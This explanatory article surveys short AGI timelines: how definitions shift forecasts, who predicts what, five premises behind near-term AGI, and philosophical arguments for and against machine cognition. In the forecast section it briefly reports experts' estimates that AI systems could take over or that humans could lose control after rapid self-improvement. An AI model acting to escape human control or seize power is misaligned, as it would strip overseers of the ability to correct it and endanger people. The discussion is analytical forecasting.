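# Why some AI optimists and doomers expect AGI within a few years, and what they assume

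## What a short AGI timeline is, and who holds one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, from writing software to running a research programme. There is no agreed test for whether a system has reached it, but researchers, company heads and forecasters still publish estimates of when it will arrive, called timelines. Five years ago, most experts expected AGI around the middle of the century. As of the end of 2026, some leaders of the large AI companies, and some of the people most afraid of what those companies are doing, expect it before 2030.

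A short AGI timeline is the belief that there is at least an even chance of AGI within about five years. Both optimists and doomers can hold one, though they often agree on little else. In this debate, an optimist expects advanced AI to go well on balance. "Doomer" is an informal name, not always an insult, for someone who thinks an AI-caused catastrophe is highly probable. People call their estimate of that probability P(doom), the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable.

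### Which AGI?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions of AGI that forecasters and companies use. The team discloses that language models drafted most of the prose and says humans checked the citations. One of the best-known definitions is in OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. It doesn't specify which work counts or how much "most" is. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A forecasting group called the AI Futures Project prefers a much harder target, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks,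 including learning new skills.

A system that outperforms the best lawyers and engineers can also do the work of ordinary ones, so any system that meets the TED-AI standard also meets Alexander's. A consistent forecaster will therefore expect Alexander's standard to be met either first or at the same time. Choosing the easier standard can make a forecast earlier even if the forecaster knows nothing more about AI.

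A 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a rough idea of how much forecasts can depend on the definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two similar-sounding milestones. Some of that gap must come from phrasing, because framing the question differently can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The forecasting site Metaculus, whose criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many, had a community median of about 2033 in early 2026. That comparison is weaker evidence about definitions, because the forecasters were different people answering at a later date.

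The AI Futures Project's date for AGI hardly depends on which milestone counts as AGI. Its milestones, partly set out in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), run from an Automated Coder (full automation of coding) to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). Between them are TED-AI and the Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, which can take over all of AI research. In late 2026 the group's forecasters expected a SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. They expect the two at nearly the same time because they think a SAR would quickly build its own successors. Someone who doubts that will expect the milestones to be spread over decades, so their date for AGI will depend almost entirely on how they define it.

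Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has built timeline models herself, thinks people overlook how much a timeline depends on the definition of AGI. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people who expect AGI in one or two years are disproportionately likely to mean a mild version of it. She offers no count, so this is an insider's impression, but it is a good reason to ask anyone who gives a startling date what exactly they expect to happen by then.

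A date can also refer to when the first system works, when it spreads through the economy, or when its effects show in wages and output. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, who could both be right. Alexander estimates that once AI is able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, there is a 25% chance that it actually does half of them within three years, and a 50% chance within ten. Mowshowitz's list of events people count down to includes humans dropping out of AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone.

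### Most likely year and median

A full timeline is a probability distribution that divides 100% of a forecaster's belief among all possible dates for AGI, including "never". Most public statements reduce this to a single year, but two different years could reasonably be chosen. A hypothetical forecaster at the end of 2026 can illustrate the difference.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
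|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 7% | 47% |
| 2031 | 5% | 52% |
| 2032–2040 | 20% in all | 72% |
| After 2040, or never | 28% | |

Her most likely single year for AGI (the mode) is 2028. Her median, the first year by which she thinks AGI is at least 50% likely to have arrived, is 2031. The median is later because she puts 48% of her probability after 2031, spread so thinly over many years that none of them is as likely as 2028. She can therefore say without contradiction that 2028 is the most likely year for AGI and that AGI will probably not exist by the end of 2028. An average date would not help, because "never" cannot be included in an average.

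If 2028 ends without AGI and nothing else changes her mind, she removes the 28% she had placed on 2027 and 2028 and scales up the rest. Her median then moves to about 2037, assuming she had spread the 20% for 2032–2040 evenly. This shift comes from arithmetic alone, though critics who mock forecasts for receding as the date approaches are sometimes right.

Real distributions have this shape too. Alexander gives AGI, as he defines it, a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He attributes the remaining 25% largely to the possibility that he is wrong about everything. Although he co-wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known short-timeline scenario, his median of 2034 is too late to count as a short timeline in the sense used here. Most people would still find a 25% chance by 2027 alarming.

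Many of the forecasts from late 2026 are also conditional. The AI Futures Project's dates, for example, assume that no one deliberately slows development much. If governments or companies did pause, and AGI came in 2033, the forecast of 2027 would be neither right nor wrong.

### Who expects what

When AGI arrives and whether it goes well are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), illustrates the distinction. It brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel had expected a fight but found that they agreed on a lot. Erdil sees around a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability) will produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance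 above 50%. Neither thinks the gap between their estimates is huge, and both think the world needs a plan either way. Eleven days earlier, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Patel interviewed Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

Some optimists who expect AGI soon have appeared on *Doom Debates*, a show whose host, Liron Shapira, is worried about AI. *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* (Shapira) features Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator with a background in investment banking, and *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (Shapira, 2026) features Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist. Neither man is an AI researcher by trade. A third episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (Shapira, 2026), discusses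 the researcher Steven Byrnes's view that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are not the final form of AI.

The sources for company leaders' views are less direct. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports on an interview that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave to *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*. Thezvi's *AI #197* summarizes the latest essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C.* reports the most recent timeline from Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI programmer, which dates from October 2025.

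| | Who | Latest statement | Milestone meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and good | Prakash Narayanan | Second half of 2026, to Shapira: within a year; P(doom) by 2050 "literally zero" | Recursive self-improvement: AI systems developing better AI systems, which do the same |
| Soon and good | Mike Israetel | February 2026, in a post he later discussed with Shapira: by 2027; low P(doom) | Superintelligence |
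| Soon and bad | Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026, to Patel: slightly more likely than not in 2027; humans then probably lose control, unless the companies slow down substantially | Full automation of AI research |
| Soon and bad | Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Late 2026, in thezvi: median 2027; "very worried" about loss of control within 3–12 months | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| Soon and bad | Paul Christiano | November 2026, to Patel: about 1 in 3 within a year if nobody slows down; takeover risk over that year nearer 10% than 1% | AI much better than humans at almost everything |
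| Later and good | Ege Erdil | November 2026, to Patel: median 2040; does not expect AI to kill everyone in the next few years | Full automation |
| Later and bad | Steven Byrnes | 2026, through Shapira: no year; expects a new kind of AI first; another episode title gives 90% P(doom) | Superintelligence |
| Soon, neither label | Demis Hassabis | 2026, in Tom's Guide: two to three years | AGI, as human-level AI |
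| Soon, neither label | Dario Amodei | Late 2026, in thezvi: calls for laws on frontier AI; his company has forecast early 2027 | "Powerful AI" |
| Later, outlook not stated | Andrej Karpathy | October 2025, in Twyman: another decade | AGI |

Several of these placings are loose. Erdil is in the "good" row because he is calmer than Kokotajlo about the coming years, which is weaker than predicting a good outcome. Byrnes is there because of his doubts about current technology, which imply "later" but are not an explicit timeline. Karpathy's entry may be out of date. He defended his long timelines in an interview that FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, dates to 17 October 2025, but Twyman reports that new coding agents had badly shaken him by December.

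Christiano gives no median in that interview. He puts the chance at one in three within a year, so he would need to add only one in six over the following four years to have a short timeline by the five-year standard. His alarm does not depend on whether his timeline counts as short. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

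Amodei fits neither label because he is building the technology on a short schedule while asking for rules to govern it. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is among the most aggressive from any company. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to state the forecast precisely enough to test and gave it about a 6% chance. Tom's Guide takes Hassabis's date from the magazine interview and a list of unsolved problems from his April interview with Y Combinator, a start-up investor. It doesn't report whether he thinks the result will be good.

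Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, probably the most famous doomers, are missing from the table for a different reason. Their book's thesis is its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is a conditional claim with no date. A reader could accept it fully and expect superintelligence in either 2028 or 2090.

### Five premises

The case for AGI soon usually draws on five claims:

1. Machines can do what minds do.
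2. Enough computing power exists, or soon will.
3. Measured progress will continue.
4. Researchers will soon find the abilities that AI systems still lack.
5. AI will speed up its own development.

AGI is possible only if premise 1 is true. If some large part of human cognitive work is beyond any possible machine, every predicted date for AGI is wrong.

Premises 2 and 4 each have a weak form and a strong one. For AGI to arrive at all, there must eventually be enough computing power, and somebody must eventually find the missing abilities. For AGI to arrive soon, both must happen within the next few years, which is much easier to doubt. Alexander, for example, worries that the world's supply of computing power will become a bottleneck around 2028, which would delay AGI without ruling it out. Hassabis says today's systems lack memory, reliable reasoning and the ability to learn from new experience,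 but he still expects AGI in two or three years, so he must think these problems will be solved quickly.

Premise 3 is only about the date. Progress could stall for twenty years and AGI could still arrive in 2060 by another route. Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, accepts that the curves go up but argues that they track tidy test problems, and that the tasks AI can finish in real research at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the curves imply. If he is right, the trend could continue and AI could reach human level on these tests years before it does in real work.

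Needing several premises to be true at once makes a short timeline less likely. Someone who thought each of the first four was 80% likely, and that they were independent, would give all four together only a 41% chance. In practice the premises are connected, because a year of fast progress makes a person more confident about both the trend and the missing abilities. The chance that all four are true is therefore higher than 41%, but still lower than 80%.

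AGI could arrive, and arrive soon, even if premise 5 is false. Alexander's basic argument for the early end of his range extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete until it passes human level. He lists self-improvement separately, as a reason progress might be even faster. Someone who trusted the task-length trend more than he does could reach a short timeline without appealing to self-improvement.

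The most extreme dates in the table do depend on AI speeding up AI research. Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the gain to AI itself and estimated the speedup at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This is Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo. He doubts that better AIs could keep improving AI over many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of computing power and data, and gives that a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

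Premise 5 can also replace premise 4. Kokotajlo accepts that current systems learn inefficiently from data, but expects the flaw to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research. Patel has argued for a year and a half that missing learning abilities limit these systems at work, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still expects superintelligence by 2030. Both timelines depend on whether AIs with these weaknesses can do the research needed to fix them.

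## The philosophical argument that cognition is computation

Most people who publish a date for AGI take it for granted that machines can do what minds do. When someone asks them why, the answer usually has this form:

1. Physical processes in the brain produce cognition: perception, memory, reasoning, language and everything else a mind does.
2. A computation can reproduce those processes to the accuracy that matters.
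3. A computer can run any computation, given enough time and memory.
4. So a computer could do what a mind does.

A reader who believes that an immaterial soul does some of the thinking will reject step 1. Most scientists accept it, as do most critics who reject the conclusion. Step 3 is close to a mathematical fact. The serious disagreements are about step 2 and how much follows from step 4.

The argument includes the phrase "to the accuracy that matters" because brains are noisy. The same person answers the same question a little differently from day to day, and she constantly loses brain cells without losing her intelligence. A copy would be accurate enough if it differed from her no more than she normally varies. But nobody knows how much of the brain's detail such a copy could leave out, so an objector can always claim that the missing detail is essential.

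Computationalism is the thesis that cognition is computation. The argument that AGI is possible does not depend on this thesis, because a computer could simulate a brain even if the brain were not computing anything, just as it can simulate a storm. Critics often object that a simulated storm gets nobody wet, but much of what a mind produces is information, and a copy of information is as good as the original. For example, a theorem proved by a simulated mathematician would still be proved. The computer scientist William Rapaport makes the same point about cognition in general in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024).

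### The Church-Turing thesis

In 1936 Alan Turing asked what a person could work out by following fixed rules with pencil and paper, without insight or luck. He reduced this work to an imaginary machine with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for its next step. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church reached independently, this Turing machine can compute anything such a person could. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea. But mathematicians have since tried many other definitions of mechanical calculation, and the reasonable ones all cover the same functions.

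Turing also showed that one machine can simulate all the others. It reads a description of another machine from its tape and carries out that machine's rules. This universal machine is the basis for step 3. It is also the reason one laptop can do the accounts and play chess.

The Church-Turing thesis does not also settle step 2, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. The thesis is about procedures that people follow, and it doesn't imply that a brain, or any other physical object, works by following a procedure. For step 2, the argument needs a physical version of the thesis, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. In this version, a universal computing machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) set it out clearly in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, although they reject the use that others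 make of it.

Deutsch found that an ordinary Turing machine can't meet this standard for quantum systems, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. An ordinary computer can still approximate a quantum system as closely as desired, but the time it needs may grow exponentially with the number of particles. If thinking depended on delicate quantum states spread across the brain, ordinary computers might be too slow to simulate it. Few neuroscientists think it does, mainly because such states should collapse almost immediately in warm, wet brain tissue.

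The physical version of the Church-Turing thesis is a conjecture about the laws of nature. Nobody has built or found a device that computes something a Turing machine can't, which is decent evidence for the thesis, but new physics could overturn it.

### Emulated brains and evolved ones

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives two arguments that human-level AI will come, neither of which depends on knowing how intelligence works. In one, he reasons that the human brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI with human-level intelligence. Engineers would record the brain's structure in fine detail, build a working model of each part and run the models together. By "machine" Chalmers means only something mechanical. The brain need not follow rules or shuffle symbols as a computer program does, as long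 as its parts behave in lawful ways that a computer can reproduce.

Chalmers adds the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to build intelligent systems, such as a war or a ban. Jesse Prinz (2013) thinks the argument's most serious problem is a defeater of this kind, because human life may end long before anyone builds the machine. Chalmers also defines "before long" as within centuries, so he could be entirely right about emulation even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2250.

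Hardly anyone who expects AGI by 2030 expects it to come from a scanned brain. The emulation argument offers one route that would work in principle, however slow, so the goal is not absurd. Engineers may find a quicker one. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

Chalmers also argues from evolution. Evolution had no goal or understanding, yet it produced human intelligence from simpler animals. Engineers can plan, copy what works and quickly discard bad designs, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and probably faster.

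Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that the evolution of humans is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Whether intelligent life arises on one Earth-like planet in ten or one in a trillion trillion, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did arise. Human intelligence might have taken a run of luck that no engineer could count on repeating.

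Shulman and Bostrom then tried to rescue the argument with evidence less distorted by this selection effect. For instance, octopuses and crows evolved some problem-solving abilities separately from apes, and humans would be here to ask the question even if they hadn't. After such corrections, Shulman and Bostrom thought a probabilistic version of the argument survived largely intact. Their warning also concerns only how hard intelligence is to produce. Even if humans are a fluke, they show that ordinary matter can think.

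Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the popular version of this argument in June 2025, when he accepted an honorary degree from the University of Toronto. He told the graduates that the brain is a biological computer, and asked why a digital computer shouldn't be able to do the same things. He was confident that AI would one day do everything people can do, but much vaguer about when.

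### From "possible" to "soon"

Sutskever's audience could have accepted every word and still expected nothing to happen in their lifetimes. Arguments about minds and machines tend to run together four claims that are worth keeping apart:

- Cognition is computation.
- A computer can simulate cognition, or otherwise do the work that cognition does.
- A computer can learn to do this from data, by methods that people already have.
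- It will happen soon.

If cognition is computation, a computer could simulate it. But being able to simulate something doesn't make it a computation, since a computer can also simulate a storm. Neither claim implies anything about learning. A program that thinks as well as a person might exist even if no amount of training on text and pictures would produce it. Something that existing methods can learn in principle may still require a thousand times more data or computing power than anyone will have this century.

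A short timeline usually depends on the last three claims. It doesn't depend on the first, because a system that did a scientist's work by a method nothing like the brain's would still count as AGI.

Sceptics also dispute different claims, often without specifying which. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorted their well-known arguments by the kind of limit claimed. Some critics think that no Turing machine could produce human-level language. Others think that the computation would take too long, that a language model could never learn to do it from a feasible amount of data, or that the network can't represent what it would need to. A few hold that language isn't a computational process, so trying to produce it by computation is a category error.

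Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of these arguments are about learning, even when they sound broader. He gives the example of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks that language models lack an internal model of the world. A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, so it could probably represent such a model, but it is unclear whether training on text would ever produce one. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the approximation theorem doesn't settle this, because it guarantees only that suitable settings for the network exist, not that training will find them.

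### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room is probably the most famous argument against thinking machines. In 1980 Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese characters and an English rulebook for matching them by shape. He knows no Chinese, but when people outside pass in questions, he follows the rules and passes out answers that could be mistaken for a native speaker's. Searle said that he still wouldn't understand a word, and neither would a computer that followed the same rules. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

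The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese, just as a person understands English though no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system that does understand. The debate has moved little in decades.

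Someone can forecast when AGI will arrive without settling whether a computer can understand anything. Searle stipulates that his Chinese room gives perfect answers. If it could also answer questions about contract law and protein chemistry equally well, it would meet the usual definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's and Alexander's, because they are about what a system can do. Chalmers also measures AI by its behaviour alone. A machine that outthought every human would change the world as much whether or not it had any understanding or inner life.

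Whether such a machine is conscious would matter a great deal to how people ought to treat it, but has no bearing on whether a company can build it by 2030. Rapaport quotes Searle as writing that "our bodies with our brains are" machines, but Searle denied that running a program could by itself give another machine the same understanding.

A sceptic could instead argue from the same starting point that a system without understanding will eventually give bad answers. That argument would be relevant to when AGI might arrive. But it makes a prediction about performance, which Searle's thought experiment can't support because it assumes that the room never makes a mistake.

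### The argument from Gödel

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can do something that no computer can. They based this argument on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. For any such system that is consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G in the system's language that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, then G would be a false statement about the system's own proofs, and proving it would lead to a contradiction. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

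Lucas argued in 1961 that this refutes the idea that the mind is a machine. A computer that produces mathematical truths is equivalent to some formal system, and that system has its own G, which the computer can't prove. A human can follow the reasoning above and see that this G is true, so Lucas concluded that no computer is the equal of a human mind. Penrose later developed the argument at book length and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no Turing machine can reproduce. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some broader sense. If Penrose is right, step 2 of the argument for thinking machines fails, at least for ordinary computers.

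Most logicians think the problem is the word "see". The mathematician has shown only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To assert G itself, she has to know that the system is consistent. She may well know that about a short list of axioms for arithmetic, but she would have no way to know it about a program complicated enough to imitate a human mathematician, including the hunches and errors. People also have a poor record of judging consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a system for the foundations of arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him it contained a contradiction.

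Even if the argument succeeded, it would not rule out most of what AGI is expected to do. It would identify a class of statements about a machine that the machine itself can't prove. Nobody's job consists of proving such statements, so a company could automate the work of its lawyers, programmers and chemists with machines that can't prove them.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have argued since their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible. They accept that the mind is entirely physical, but they argue that a computer can run only the models that people or their learning methods can construct, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a human being.

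They divide the world into systems whose behaviour explicit equations can capture and complex systems. Complex systems evolve, depend on their context, constantly exchange energy with their surroundings and never settle into a fixed set of possible states. A person is a complex system living among other complex systems. Mathematics can model such systems only partly, and for limited purposes.

The formal argument in Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 essay centers on a property called non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if watching one example of it for long enough gives the same average as watching many examples at one moment. They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, the money grows by 5% a round, since half of 1.5 plus half of 0.6 is 1.05. But a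 single player who keeps playing loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss multiply her money by 0.9. If everyone starts with $100, a player with ten wins and ten losses has about $35 after twenty rounds, while the average holding is about $265 because a few lucky players hold most of the money.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machine learning relies on the future resembling the past. A training method adjusts a model until its errors on a sample of data are small. Theory guarantees small errors on later data only if those data come from the same distribution as the sample. Human life keeps producing situations that no sample contained, so the guarantee does not hold, and they conclude that machines will never cope with human life as people do.

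That conclusion is stronger than the reasoning supports. A method without a guarantee may still work, and people have no guarantee either when they enter a new situation. The gamble doesn't help the argument much, because it is non-ergodic but anybody can model it exactly in a couple of lines. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is far simpler than a real complex system. But then non-ergodicity alone can't make the mind impossible to model, and the argument depends mostly on the looser idea of complexity.

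They also respond to the physicalist argument. They point out that the physical Church-Turing thesis is a conjecture, and that it would let someone simulate a system only if they had its equations and starting state. For a brain, nobody could measure the starting state, which includes roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the environment they constantly exchange energy and information with. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever simulate a brain particle by particle. It is a weaker objection to a coarser simulation, and barely an objection to a system that does what a brain does in another way.

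Landgrebe and Smith's remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one path through an unpredictable world and couldn't forecast what would happen next. That seems to ask too much, because a living brain can't forecast it either. They define intelligence as responding adequately to unpredictable situations without preparation, and an exact simulation would do that as well as the brain did.

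Rapaport replied to Landgrebe and Smith's book in 2024. He points out that "cannot" may mean that no known mathematics can model complex systems, or that no mathematics ever could. Their argument depends on the second meaning, but according to Rapaport they give evidence only for the first. When mathematicians call something impossible, they can usually prove it, as Turing did when he showed that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. The book contains no such proof. To rule out new mathematics, it cites Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that a big enough revolution would come. Rapaport answers that two great physicists' doubts don't settle the matter, and that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have had the same doubts about calculus.

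Rapaport also thinks Landgrebe and Smith set the target too high by asking for a model that predicts the brain's behaviour almost exactly. He distinguishes emulation, which copies how a thing works in detail, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. There is no standard human brain to copy, and AGI only has to fall within the range of human ability. He adds that an AI that failed to understand puns might still rule the world. Landgrebe and Smith ask that a self-driving car be as reliable as a mathematical proof, while Rapaport would settle for fewer serious accidents than human drivers have. People get by with incomplete and mistaken pictures of the world, and he suspects that a mind that left nothing out would be overwhelmed by detail.

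Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 essay doesn't address Rapaport's reply, and its wording shifts between the two meanings he distinguishes. They still claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but they also say they are asserting the "in-practice unobtainability" of the relevant models. Models that are unobtainable in practice can become obtainable, so this weaker claim has to be checked regularly against what machines can do. According to Rapaport, they declared in their book that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Chatbots don't always respond appropriately, but that claim looks much less plausible than it did in 2022.

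Rapaport thinks that language models only seem to understand, and that AGI will require combining them with older methods that reason with explicit symbols. He accepts that a computer could think but doubts that today's learning methods alone will produce one that does. These two views are consistent, and it is common to hold both.

### The Ingenia theorem

Some critics accept computationalism but still think AGI is hopeless. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) value computationalism because it lets researchers state a theory of the mind precisely and check whether any mind could work that way. They deny that it makes AGI feasible, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and offer a proof that building a human-like mind by machine learning is intractable.

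Computer scientists call a method tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, n, such as n³, and intractable otherwise. For n = 100, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million, which any laptop can manage. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰, which would keep a machine doing a billion billion steps a second busy for 40,000 years.

P is the class of problems that a tractable method can solve, and NP is the class of problems for which a tractable method can check a proposed answer. Quanta Magazine (2023) illustrates the difference with sudoku, where a filled-in grid is easy to check but finding it seems to require trying many possibilities. If P and NP were the same class, a single method would make it easy to solve huge sudokus, plan global shipping routes and break most codes. Almost all computer scientists think the classes differ,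 though nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a tractable method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that AGI is intractable in this sense.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation s together with something a human being did in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Human behaviour comes from a computation, so she knows that a suitable program exists. The formal version of her task is called AI-by-Learning:

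- She receives a size limit K and a way to draw examples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours.
- She must find a program A, no longer than K, which picks a behaviour that humans might show in the situation, and does so more often than chance. In symbols, the probability that A(s) is in B_s must be at least |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).
- She has to succeed only with probability δ(n).

Here n is the length of the longest description of a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human behaviours in situation s. So |B_s|/|B| is the score for picking a behaviour at random. The margins ε(n) and δ(n) can be small but must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

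This is a very low bar. Suppose that situations are up to 1,000 bits long, about two lines of text, and that each has a million possible replies, of which a person might give any of 1,000. A program that picked replies at random would give a human-like one one time in 1,000. With a margin over chance of 1/n, which here is 1 in 1,000, Dr. Ingenia's program would pass if it gave a human-like reply one time in 500.

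To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The input is a size limit k and a source of examples, each a string of n bits labeled 0 or 1. The task is to tell whether some efficient program no longer than k predicts the label perfectly, or no program within that limit does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. "Noticeably" means by more than 1/2 raised to the power n^(1−c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1, and this margin shrinks very fast as n grows.

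Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a tractable learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the bit strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k. Chance is now 1/2.
2. Run her method on the examples to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat many times and keep the program with the best score.
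5. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

For example, suppose n is 100, both of her margins are 1/100, and c is 1/2. If a perfect program exists, each run of her method has at least a 1% chance of finding a program that is right at least 51% of the time, so 500 runs will almost certainly find one. If no good program exists, nothing she finds can be right more than about 50.1% of the time. Testing each program on 200,000 fresh examples reliably distinguishes 51% from 50.1%. The number of runs and examples needed doesn't grow too quickly with n, so the whole procedure is tractable. But Hirahara proved that no tractable procedure can distinguish these two cases, assuming, as nearly everyone does, that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. Therefore Dr. Ingenia's tractable method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

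They conclude from it that any AI engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human only under lenient testing and will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They say the same of AI built for a single broad ability, such as language or perception. They even say that existing systems fail to meet the theorem's own low standard, which is hard to believe of chatbots if the standard is anything like one human-like reply in 500. The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, so chatbots' performance at any single size can't refute it. For the same reason, the theorem can't show that a particular system at a particular size has failed.

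The theorem's target also differs from AGI as forecasters define it. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or human-level" AI as though one proof covered both, but Dr. Ingenia's task is to reproduce what people would do. A chess program can beat every human while playing moves no human would consider. Similarly, a company that wants to automate its research will accept good research produced by methods no human would use.

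### Does the proof apply to human behaviour?

Guerzhoy (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He accepts that the mathematics establishes something but denies that the result is about people. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the paper he was replying to.

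The proof uses D to mean two different things. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, her method receives data from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, and D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that works on human data might fail on data from those puzzles. It then couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The proof rules out only a method that learns every such distribution. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are impossible to learn efficiently from examples.

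Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to other tasks. The mathematics contains nothing specific to minds, so "AGI" could be replaced throughout with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The same proof would then show that learning to classify them is intractable, although a neural network did it well in 2012. It would also show that learning to tell whether an image is on average brighter or darker than a medium grey is intractable.

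Satisfiability, another famous hard problem, illustrates the same point. A computer gets a list of conditions and must decide whether anything can meet them all at once. The problem is NP-hard in general, but a fast method exists if every condition involves only two items. To prove that one particular list is hard, a person has to look at that list. Likewise, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions, and they would first need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

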